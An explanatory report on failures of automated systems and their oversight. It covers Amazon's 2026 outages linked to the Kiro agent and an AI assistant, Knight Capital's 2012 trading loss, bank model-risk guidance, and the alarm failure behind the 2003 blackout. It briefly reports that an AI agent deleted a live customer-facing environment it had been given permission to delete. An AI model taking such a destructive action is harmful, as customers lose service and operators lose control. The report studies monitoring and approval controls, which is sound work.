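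On 2 March 2026, Amazon shoppers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, the website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, reports 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. In all, Amazon had four high-severity incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

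Amazon discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. A document prepared for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with generative AI as one factor. It also said that best practices and safeguards for some new uses of the technology were not yet fully established. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times both saw this wording, and that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, which may have been because it was embarrassing or wrong.

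Amazon then said in a second rebuttal that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the 2 March outage, because the documents described by NDTV name Amazon's assistant Q as part of its cause.

If Amazon's explanation is right, the fault resembles the stuck temperature sensor in the utility example. The tool may have worked as its developers intended but used outdated information. People had presumably coped with the old wiki page for some time, because an experienced engineer can often tell when a page is out of date. This is harder to notice once an AI tool turns the page into a direct answer. The wiki is also the closest thing to a forgotten system in the Amazon case, since it remained a source of instructions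 after its contents were out of date.

The larger outage, on 5 March, had a different cause. According to NDTV, someone deployed a production change that day without using the formal documentation and approval process. NDTV does not link the change to AI. This outage accounted for about 98 percent of the orders lost in the two outages, so most of the reported damage occurred because staff were able to skip an approval step.

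### Disputed rules on who must approve a change

The press reported two new sets of rules in March, and it helps to keep them apart.

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for any change made with AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon had always had ordinary code review. A rule specifically for AI output would have been new, but Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

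Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change and record it in an approval tool, and an automated check applied Amazon's central reliability rules. In a document quoted by NDTV, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that the measures would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of Amazon's store.

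Amazon's denial does not contradict this second report, because a rule that covers every change to a critical system is not specific to engineers who use AI, even if AI was one of the reasons for it. The reset is therefore fairly well supported, but the senior sign-off remains in dispute.

The reset is probably the better rule because engineers can look up whether a system is on the list of 335 systems. They may not agree on what counts as a change made with AI, particularly if a person wrote the code after asking an assistant for advice, as in the wiki incident. Process plants call similar rules management of change.

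### Adoption targets came before the controls

By February 2026 Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to TechRadar. About 60 percent of its retail engineering teams had adopted AI practices by that month, and the company expected 80 percent to do so, according to an internal document first reported by Business Insider and described in People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*. Most teams were supposed to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 were aiming for ten times the output. Amazon's most senior executives tracked progress.

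Faster releases mean more work for reviewers. If a team makes 10 changes a week and two people each spend half an hour checking every change, review takes 10 hours of staff time. Tripling the releases raises that to 30 hours, unless reviewers spend less time on each change. Meanwhile, Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, by Roytburg's figures. Several engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents as a result, according to Techzine. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more disruption.

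The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that in May 2026 Amazon withdrew KiroRank, a dashboard that ranked employees by how much they used AI, after some of them had set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the rankings. A company spokesperson described the dashboard as an informal initiative, according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. However, Amazon itself had set the weekly target for AI use.

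*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in October 2026 to stress results for customers over the amount of AI they use. In the memo announcing the change, senior engineers call measures such as AI usage "deeply flawed", but say they correlate well with the results that matter and expect that to continue for some time (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). The change concerns how Amazon judges its engineers, not what an agent may do in production.

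Amazon released Kiro in July 2025, and according to Treadwell's document, the trend of incidents began in the third quarter of that year. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the December interruption, at least five months after Kiro's launch, and added the two-reviewer rule for critical retail systems in March 2026. It was therefore measuring how many engineers used AI before it had settled how to check the AI's work, though this doesn't prove that the adoption targets caused the outages.

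### Rapid deployment more than neglect

Kiro was in operational use, because it changed a service that customers were using. The assistant in the wiki incident was closer to the Epic model, since it gave advice that a person acted on.

The danger existed as soon as Kiro had permission to delete a live environment, and nothing suggests that the agent got worse over time. Local validation would have meant giving Kiro the same role on a copy of Cost Explorer, setting it a range of faults to fix, and checking whether it ever deleted anything customers would need.

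Amazon reviewed incidents effectively but lacked a reliable check before a change took effect. It says it has used a formal process for analysing errors for more than two decades, and its retail engineers discuss outages every week. These reviews led the company to tighten its rules after both the December and the March incidents. Periodic reviews of Kiro would not have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, but a colleague who had to approve the deletion might well have stopped it.

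Amazon's use of coding agents is a better example of rapid deployment than of set-and-forget adoption. Permissions and review didn't keep up with use of the agents, but the failures were obvious, and Amazon added controls within months. By contrast, many health care organisations kept the original sepsis model for years after its replacement came out.

The lesson about permissions should apply to other infrastructure, where an agent may also inherit access designed for experienced staff. Other operators are less likely to recover as quickly as Amazon did. Engineers can rebuild a cloud environment from a template, but a water utility cannot take back water it has already sent out with the wrong chemical dose. Some mistakes by agents will also be harder to notice than a failed checkout. If an agent disabled a backup while the main service kept running, customers would notice nothing until the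 main service failed.

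## Knight Capital's trading failure of 2012

The software behind Knight Capital's $460 million loss in August 2012 was conventional automation, not AI. The case is useful because a regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), documented which reviews the firm skipped and which it did poorly. Amazon's postmortem of the Kiro incident, by contrast, is an internal document.

Most of the detail comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the two sides never argued them at a hearing.

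### A disused function left on live servers

Knight was a New Jersey stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

SMARS had once used a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded so far and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. If a customer wanted Q shares and the child orders had traded q₁, q₂ and so on, Power Peg carried on only while

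q₁ + q₂ + … < Q

An order for 1,000 shares, filled 100 at a time, would therefore end after ten trades.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on servers that traded every day, where an order could still trigger it. In 2005 the firm moved the counter that made Power Peg stop to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps, so that another application could use it. This left Power Peg unable to stop when it should. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, presumably because nobody was using it. The code stayed broken for the next seven years, but it never ran, so it produced no errors for anyone to notice.

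### The release for the New York Stock Exchange

In 2012 Knight changed SMARS so that its customers could join the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange pilot scheme for small investors' orders. The timetable was tight, since the SEC approved the scheme on 3 July and it opened on 1 August. But the SEC did not list haste among the causes of the failure, and Knight would have lacked the same procedures even with more time.

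Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which function would handle an order. "Yes" selected the function for the exchange's scheme on servers with the new code, but still selected Power Peg on servers with the old code. Reusing the flag was therefore safe only if every server received the new code.

Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the code onto a few servers at a time over successive days, which is normally a careful way to release software. But a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check, although other groups at Knight had written procedures for releasing code.

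### Forty-five minutes on 1 August

At 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Reading them might not have been enough, because Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier and "disabled" sounds harmless. But someone assigned to investigate the error would have had almost an hour and a half to do so before trading began.

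When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not pass this to SMARS.

Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Undoing the latest release is a common response when software fails just after an update, but it works only if the previous version was safe, and Knight's had been unsafe since 2005. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so Power Peg began running on those servers too.

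In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Some investors got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and others got a better one.

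### Controls that could not stop the router

Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The unwanted trades were going into an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's positions that morning came to about $6.65 billion.

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build something better.

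SMARS also had no check comparing the orders it sent with the orders it received. Even a crude check would have caught the error as it happened, because the router was sending thousands of child orders for each parent order.

At any time in the previous year, reviewers could have found that nothing would automatically stop SMARS if it malfunctioned, though no periodic review could have caught the fault during those 45 minutes. Knight's failure therefore illustrates the need for continuing review as well as testing before release.

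### The market access rule

The SEC adopted the market access rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, because their mistakes can harm other people who trade there. Under the rule, a broker must:

- have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, before they reach the market;
- keep a written description of its controls;
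- review at least once a year whether the controls are effective;
- have its chief executive certify each year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule.

Knight began assessing its controls before the first compliance date in July 2011 and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight's staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

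The firm then adopted written procedures for regular reviews. A supervisory team conducted the reviews, a senior member of the relevant business unit approved them, and a compliance analyst was supposed to go over them twice a year. But staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The written description of the controls was also so incomplete that reviewers spent considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate anything. Knight did not add one trading desk to the description until July 2012, although that desk had produced erroneous trades in the preceding months.

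Knight also had a warning from an earlier accident. In October 2011, after a weekend test, the same desk kept using test data when real trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certification that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error.

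The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls and software development process.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the release could have prevented the failure, as could including the emails in the firm's monitoring. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter seven years earlier. None of these measures required advanced technology. Knight scheduled reviews and assigned people to approve them, so it does not fit the usual picture of an operator that never checked or checked only once. However, its staff did not ask whether the controls were sufficient.

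The lessons about releases, alerts and the ability to stop a system apply well to AI. A cap on the total number of shares sent to the market works whether a fixed rule or a neural network places the orders. The advice on testing applies less well because an AI agent's responses can vary. One suitable test order sent to the eighth server would have exposed Knight's fault, but one successful test of an AI agent would provide much weaker evidence of what it will do next.

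### How banks review models

Banks have a more developed practice of reviewing the models they use, for example to estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which both supervise US banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. SR 11-7 would not have covered Knight's router, SMARS, because Knight was a broker and SMARS carried out orders without estimating anything. The guidance is still relevant because it describes continuing review in detail.

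A bank starts with an inventory of its models. For each model, it should record the purpose, the inputs, any restrictions on use, the person responsible, and when the bank last validated it and next plans to. One party keeps the list for the whole firm and includes recently retired models. With a similar list of retired functions, someone at Knight might have remembered that Power Peg was still on the servers.

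The next step is independent validation, in which people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result examine its design, data and performance. This should normally happen before the model goes into use, and a model with serious problems should stay out of use or be tightly restricted. Banks also have to validate vendor models against their own outcomes, which many hospitals did not do with the Epic sepsis model.

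Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what actually happened. A standard example is value at risk, an estimate of the trading loss that a bank should rarely exceed. If a bank sets it at the 99 percent level, losses should exceed the estimate on about 1 trading day in 100, or two or three days in a year of 250. If they exceed it on eight days, the bank should suspect the model, because an accurate one would produce eight or more such days only about 0.4 percent of the time, assuming the days are independent. Banks should also check whether the bad days cluster, because three in one week could indicate a problem even when the yearly total looks normal.

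Some outcomes take years to appear, such as whether a borrower repays a long loan. For these models, banks should also track early-warning measures from soon after launch.

Between full validations, staff carry out ongoing monitoring. They check that input data are still accurate, compare the model with alternatives and log every change to its code. They also track overrides, the cases where a person rejects the model's output. If overrides are frequent, or regularly improve the results, the model probably needs work. Other operators could track overrides with little extra work, because staff already produce the evidence whenever they reject an output.

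Finally, banks review every model at least once a year to decide whether it still works and whether the existing validation is enough. The annual review does not have to include a full revalidation, but the guidance recommends one at a fixed interval and requires validation after material changes. Each model has an owner who is accountable for it, and risk-control staff have the authority to restrict its use.

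### What replaced the guidance in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps most of the same practices but makes them less prescriptive.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review interval | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
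| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Sufficiently independent experts, with rigour mattering more than organisational structure |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Failure to follow it | Falls short of what supervisors expect | No supervisory criticism, though unsafe practices can still lead to action |

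The new guidance applies to AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not to generative or agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory behind it, a description that fits Knight's router.

Commentators in American Banker disagree about what the AI exclusion means. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to resolve many concerns about AI themselves, while *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks still need to govern these tools. The second reading is closer to the text, because regulators call on banks in a footnote to use their own risk management to choose controls for systems the guidance does not cover. However, the footnote gives banks very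 little information about how to test an agent.

The agencies promised to ask for public comment on model risk and AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Supervisors have also begun asking more about AI in their examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that federal regulators are asking banks how they monitor AI agents and could shut them down.

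On 4 November the OCC went further and issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, under an executive order, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The framework concentrates on generative AI and agents, and covers kill switches for agents that act incorrectly. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's point that validating a system once may not be enough when a vendor's update or a new prompt can change its behaviour.

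Examiners can sort uses of AI into four tiers, based mainly on the possible consequences and how much the system does without a person. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft documents. Knight's losses support this approach, since the danger of SMARS came from what it could do, however simple its rules were.

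The framework does not create new requirements for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). So by late 2026, US bank supervisors had guidance for older kinds of models and a list of topics for examining newer AI, but neither imposed binding standards for review.

### Whether validation becomes paperwork

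The main complaint about model risk management is that staff produce validation documents to satisfy an examiner while the model keeps running unchanged. The consultancy CRA (2026) contrasts banks that build durable governance with those that treat model risk "primarily as a compliance exercise". CRA sells help with this work, so its remark is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Knight is better evidence that it can happen, even under a binding rule. The firm had review procedures, approvals and a signed certificate, but the SEC still found its reviews inadequate.

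Paperwork also takes staff time, which matters most at small banks. The OCC clarified in 2025 that community banks did not have to validate their models every year. Examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models if its approach suited its risks, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC already judged validation by its results. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive, skill and influence to get a model changed. The agencies suggested looking for cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or how it used one, so completed forms alone would not be enough.

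Knight's experience also suggests that cutting documentation can make reviews worse. Its reviewers lost time because of an incomplete description of the firm's controls, and with a written release procedure, staff could have caught the missed server. The firm needed accurate documents and reviewers who would check them for gaps.

The reply makes a persuasive case for what good validation looks like, but it does not show that most banks achieve it. A bank could get some idea of whether it does by counting the models its validators restricted, changed or rejected in the past year. A count of zero might mean that all the models were sound, so the bank would also need to check them against actual outcomes.

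## The alarm and monitoring software behind the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The grid lost 61,800 megawatts (MW) of load, the power that customers were drawing. Some Americans waited four days for electricity, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

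The software was conventional, as it was at Knight Capital. Knight's staff could see their positions building up, but controllers at FirstEnergy, the utility where the blackout began, took about an hour and a half to realise that their control-room alarms had stopped altogether.

### Alarms, state estimators and contingency analysis

A control room collects far more readings from substations and power plants than people can watch. An alarm processor checks the readings and alerts controllers when a device changes state, such as a switch opening, or when a measurement passes a limit, such as voltage falling too low.

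The readings don't cover the whole grid, and some are wrong. A state estimator computes the condition of the grid that best fits the readings available. In the textbook version, zᵢ is a measurement, x is the set of voltages across the grid, hᵢ(x) is what the measurement should be if x is right, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The estimator looks for the x that minimises

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

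The function h depends on which lines are in service. If a line has failed but the model still includes it, no x will fit the readings well. The estimator then either gives an answer with a large mismatch or finds no answer.

Contingency analysis starts from the estimate and simulates the loss of individual lines and power plants. The industry's rules required a utility to be able to lose any one of them without overloading the others, a condition known as N-1 security. After a loss, the utility had 30 minutes to restore that condition.

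### The coordinator's estimator

FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was MISO, which monitored the grid in its part of the Midwest and was supposed to warn utilities of trouble. At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a solution with a large mismatch because its model did not show that another utility's line was out of service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status, and had good results from the estimator and the contingency analysis by 13:07. He then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

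Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator still could not find a solution because the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had failed at 14:02 and its status did not feed into MISO's model automatically. A MISO controller mistakenly told the engineer that the line was working, and MISO did not learn that it was out until staff called PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, at about 15:29. MISO's tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread out of control.

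MISO regarded both tools as still under development, so this is not a clear case of set-and-forget adoption. The analyst checked that his repair had worked but not that the estimator was running on schedule again. If the trigger had been on, the estimator would still have failed after 14:02, but staff would probably have noticed within five minutes instead of almost 40.

### FirstEnergy's alarms stop

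FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The company's analysis suggests that the alarm process stalled while handling one event, and that new data then piled up and overflowed the memory set aside for them. The rest of the control system mostly kept working, and it continued to send accurate readings to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, while FirstEnergy's own controllers had no alarms.

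When the main server failed at 14:41, its software, including the stalled alarm process, moved automatically to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The servers paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who had restarted the main server by 15:08. The start-up diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm process was still frozen. The IT staff did not check with the control room that alarms were coming through, and the Task Force found no sign that they had told the controllers about the server failures.

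There were other clues. Screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59. The pens on several paper charts drew flat lines because the computer was repeating the last valid measurement. Investigators found no indication that any controller noticed or reported the flat lines. One controller's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written the entry later.

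Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's main 345-kilovolt lines were failing one after another:

| Time | What happened on the grid | What FirstEnergy's controllers heard |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips (disconnects automatically) and reconnects | AEP calls at 14:32 and again at 15:19 to ask about it |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails, carrying 44% of its rated load | Nothing about this line |
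| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails at 88% of its rating | Power plants report voltage spikes from 15:35, and MISO calls at 15:36 about a possible overload |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good, at 93% of its emergency rating | AEP calls at 15:45 |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips under heavy overload | PJM had warned of the overload at 15:56 |

FirstEnergy's controllers told AEP that they saw no problem because they had no alarms. They were judging callers' reports against the faulty alarm display. AEP's staff had confirmed the first trip at their own end of the line, but after the second call the missing alarms misled them too, and they dismissed that evidence as a "fluke".

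When the power plants called, a FirstEnergy controller suggested that it might be "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 another told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." The controllers might have recognized the problem earlier if they had shared what they knew, but they kept separate handwritten logs, and some worked across the hall from each other.

FirstEnergy put the control system into service in 1995 and last made major updates in 1998. The system's alarm processing had failed before, and one employee told investigators that such failures were not unusual. Yet the company had no alert to tell controllers that the alarms were down, and no procedure for testing its monitoring tools properly after a repair. This was close to set-and-forget adoption, although FirstEnergy had applied minor fixes, had already decided to replace the system, and said that this particular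 kind of failure was new.

The loss of the Sammis–Star line cut the last 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the south-east of the state. Power surged through neighbouring areas, and automatic relays disconnected line after line. Many of these relays were meant to isolate short circuits, but their settings made them respond to overloads too. By 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis–Star tripped, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

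### How much the software contributed

Trees caused the first three line failures in the table's final sequence: Harding–Chamberlin, Hanna–Juniper and the permanent loss of Star–South Canton. All three lines were within their emergency ratings when they touched overgrown trees. Near Star–South Canton, investigators found the stump of a 14-year-old tree in the middle of the strip that FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear. The company cut trees on a five-year cycle, so its crews had probably left that one standing at least twice. Its inspectors also flew over each line twice a year, but they could not reliably judge from the air how close the trees were. If the trees had been properly trimmed, the three lines would probably have stayed in service even without alarms.

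FirstEnergy also understood its own grid poorly. It had not adequately studied how voltage around Cleveland and Akron would hold up if several parts of the grid failed. After Eastlake 5, one of the area's power plants, shut down at 13:31, the company did not run a contingency analysis. The automatic version of this analysis had caused trouble since 1995, so staff ran it by hand when they had doubts about the grid. With working alarms, they would have learned that the Harding–Chamberlin line was out, but without the analysis they might still not have known that losing one more line could now cause an overload.

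Coordination was also weak. MISO received signals that FirstEnergy's circuit breakers had opened, but its controllers had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they did not discover the Harding–Chamberlin failure until that evening. AEP and PJM spent critical minutes arranging a 350 MW cut in power transfers that would have done little to relieve the overload. FirstEnergy used a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for the Sammis–Star line, while its neighbours used an emergency limit of 1,076, which may be why FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload that PJM reported.

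Working alarms would mainly have given FirstEnergy time. In the Task Force's modelling, cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. This cut would have been about an eighth of FirstEnergy's customer demand at 15:00. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes an investigator, Silverstein, who thought the result would have been "a local Ohio problem". Acting earlier would have required a smaller cut, since in the model disconnecting 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have kept Sammis–Star in service.

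But FirstEnergy may not have been able to do this. It had no automatic scheme for disconnecting customers in such an emergency and could switch off few of them remotely. Its controllers had never trained on a simulator. After the blackout, the industry's reliability council, NERC, ordered the company to develop the ability to cut 1,500 MW within ten minutes. The Task Force thought a large cut might already have been too late by 15:46, four minutes after a controller reported the fault to IT.

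BTW Media, a trade outlet, rightly objects to accounts that blame the blackout on a single defective application. The alarm failure didn't bring down any lines, but it took away most of the time people had to respond.

### Telling a failed alarm from a quiet grid

An alarm processor that has stopped working shows the same blank display as one with nothing to report, and the natural assumption for controllers is that nothing is wrong. Automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, may have made that assumption more tempting.

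A long silence is still informative if staff know how many alarms to expect. Suppose that alarms normally arrive independently at an average rate of λ per hour, and that the chance of the processor having failed was f before the silence began. After t hours without an alarm, the chance that it has failed is

f / (f + (1 − f)e^(−λt))

Suppose, to use invented figures, that f is 1 in 1,000 and a busy afternoon brings six alarms an hour. After 30 minutes without an alarm, the chance of a failure is only 2 percent, but it rises to 29 percent after an hour and 89 percent after an hour and a half.

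FirstEnergy's controllers took that long to suspect the processor, and NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) holds them partly responsible for not realising that new alarms had stopped. That seems a little harsh, because people are poor at noticing something that hasn't happened, particularly while answering telephones. A simple timer could have warned the controllers that no alarm had arrived for 30 minutes.

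A timer is less useful where alarms are rare. If a site gets one alarm a week, staff can learn almost nothing from a silent afternoon about whether the alarm works. They have to trigger it deliberately, as process plants do when they proof-test safety devices.

Checking that a program is running is not enough. FirstEnergy's IT staff made that check at 15:08, and it gave them false confidence. A better test would have sent a harmless event, such as a simulated switch opening, through the whole system to see whether an alarm appeared on a controller's screen. That would have exposed the fault an hour before the blackout.

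### What the reliability standards require

In 2003 NERC wrote the industry's reliability rules but could not enforce them, and its policies had no detailed requirements for monitoring or testing control-room software. The Task Force's first demand was mandatory rules with substantial penalties. Congress and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) later made the standards mandatory, as BTW Media notes.

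Specific rules on the health of monitoring tools took much longer. In support of two new standards, NERC submitted to FERC the 2003 blackout report, a 2008 study of real-time tools, and a report on a 2011 outage in the Southwest. FERC issued its order on the standards in September 2016, 13 years after the blackout, according to a letter NERC sent to FERC that November.

NERC's *TOP-010-1* covers the companies that run transmission lines and those that balance supply and demand. Its fourth requirement, which deals directly with FirstEnergy's fault, is that each company must have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies its controllers when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), which explains a later version, gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. In a typical design, the alarm processor sends a regular signal,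 and a separate program raises a warning if the signal stops.

The standard also requires companies to have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis that controllers rely on, using criteria such as how far the results differ from live measurements and whether the software reached a solution. The procedure must describe how controllers will see that quality. A coordinator such as MISO comes under the companion standard in NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1*, which requires a procedure for the quality of real-time data. MISO's trouble began with an error in such data, a line whose status nobody had updated.

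These rules have some weaknesses. During drafting, NERC changed the duty to "resolve" certain problems into a duty to "address" them, which NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016) describes as a clarification. The change is reasonable, since a company may be unable to fix faulty data from somebody else, but it also lets a company comply while the fault remains. The evidence of compliance can also be weak. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* accepts system specifications, among other things, as evidence of an alarm monitor, although a specification can show only that a company bought a monitor, not that it works.

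The Task Force had gone further and asked for independent experts to test and certify control systems every year. Such tests might also show whether backup equipment would work. In 2017, NERC proposed a separate rule that calls for coordinators' monitoring systems to run over redundant infrastructure. Redundancy protects well against a broken computer, but FirstEnergy's backup took over the same stalled software and then failed too.

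Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works because, as BTW Media points out, the public record contains no current data on alarm health, backup tests or drill results. Still, requiring an alarm monitor is a clear improvement on 2003, because a company without one is now breaking a rule.

### AI tools in the control room

Grid organisations are now considering AI for the same work. ERCOT argues that machine learning can help controllers decide faster at critical moments. PJM, the coordinator that tried to warn FirstEnergy in 2003, is more cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI has enormous potential but will take time to deliver all of it, and lists five needs that PJM must meet to deploy AI and sustain it in the long term.

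NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper describes rapid growth in available products and a power system that is becoming more complex to run. The white paper is not binding, so the mandatory duties still come from the standards.

The requirement for an alarm monitor depends on what a tool does, whatever its technology, so on a plain reading a company that used AI as its alarm processor would need a monitor for it. If AI supplied part of the analysis that a company uses to assess its grid in real time, the company's procedure for judging the quality of that analysis should also cover the AI. An assistant that only summarises alarms or suggests actions, alongside the required tools, seems to fall outside both duties, though controllers might still come to depend on it.

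AI also makes it harder to define a failure. FirstEnergy's alarm process stopped, and a good heartbeat monitor should detect that. Suppose instead that an AI tool sorts alarms by importance and puts the loss of a major line on the fourth page. The tool is still running, so its heartbeat is normal, but the controllers see a quiet screen, just as they did in 2003.

To test a tool that ranks alarms, a company could replay recorded emergencies, such as the line failures of 14 August 2003, and check that the important alarms appear at the top. It could also keep the unsorted list available to operators and have someone regularly review a sample of the alarms that the tool ranked low.

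Some AI tools will be easier to check than others. A state estimator produces a measure of its error each time it runs, because staff can compare its answer with the meter readings. A language model's summary of an outage has no such measure and may read just as smoothly when it leaves out the line that matters, so the company has to check it separately against the original alarms.

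## Electricity demand forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns, and how fast a failing model can be noticed

FirstEnergy's controllers worked for about an hour and a half without realising that their alarms had stopped. When demand forecasts went wrong at grid operators across Europe and North America in spring 2020, staff noticed quickly and corrected the forecasts while continuing to use them. Most of these forecasts came from statistical or machine-learning models fitted to past data, which count as AI in the broad sense.

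### How operators forecast demand

Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment, and operators can store very little electricity, so forecast errors are costly. If the forecast is too low, staff may have to find extra plants in a hurry. If it is too high, they pay for plants they end up not needing, and customers eventually bear the cost, as a manager at the grid operator MISO explained to Tomich (2020) in *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*.

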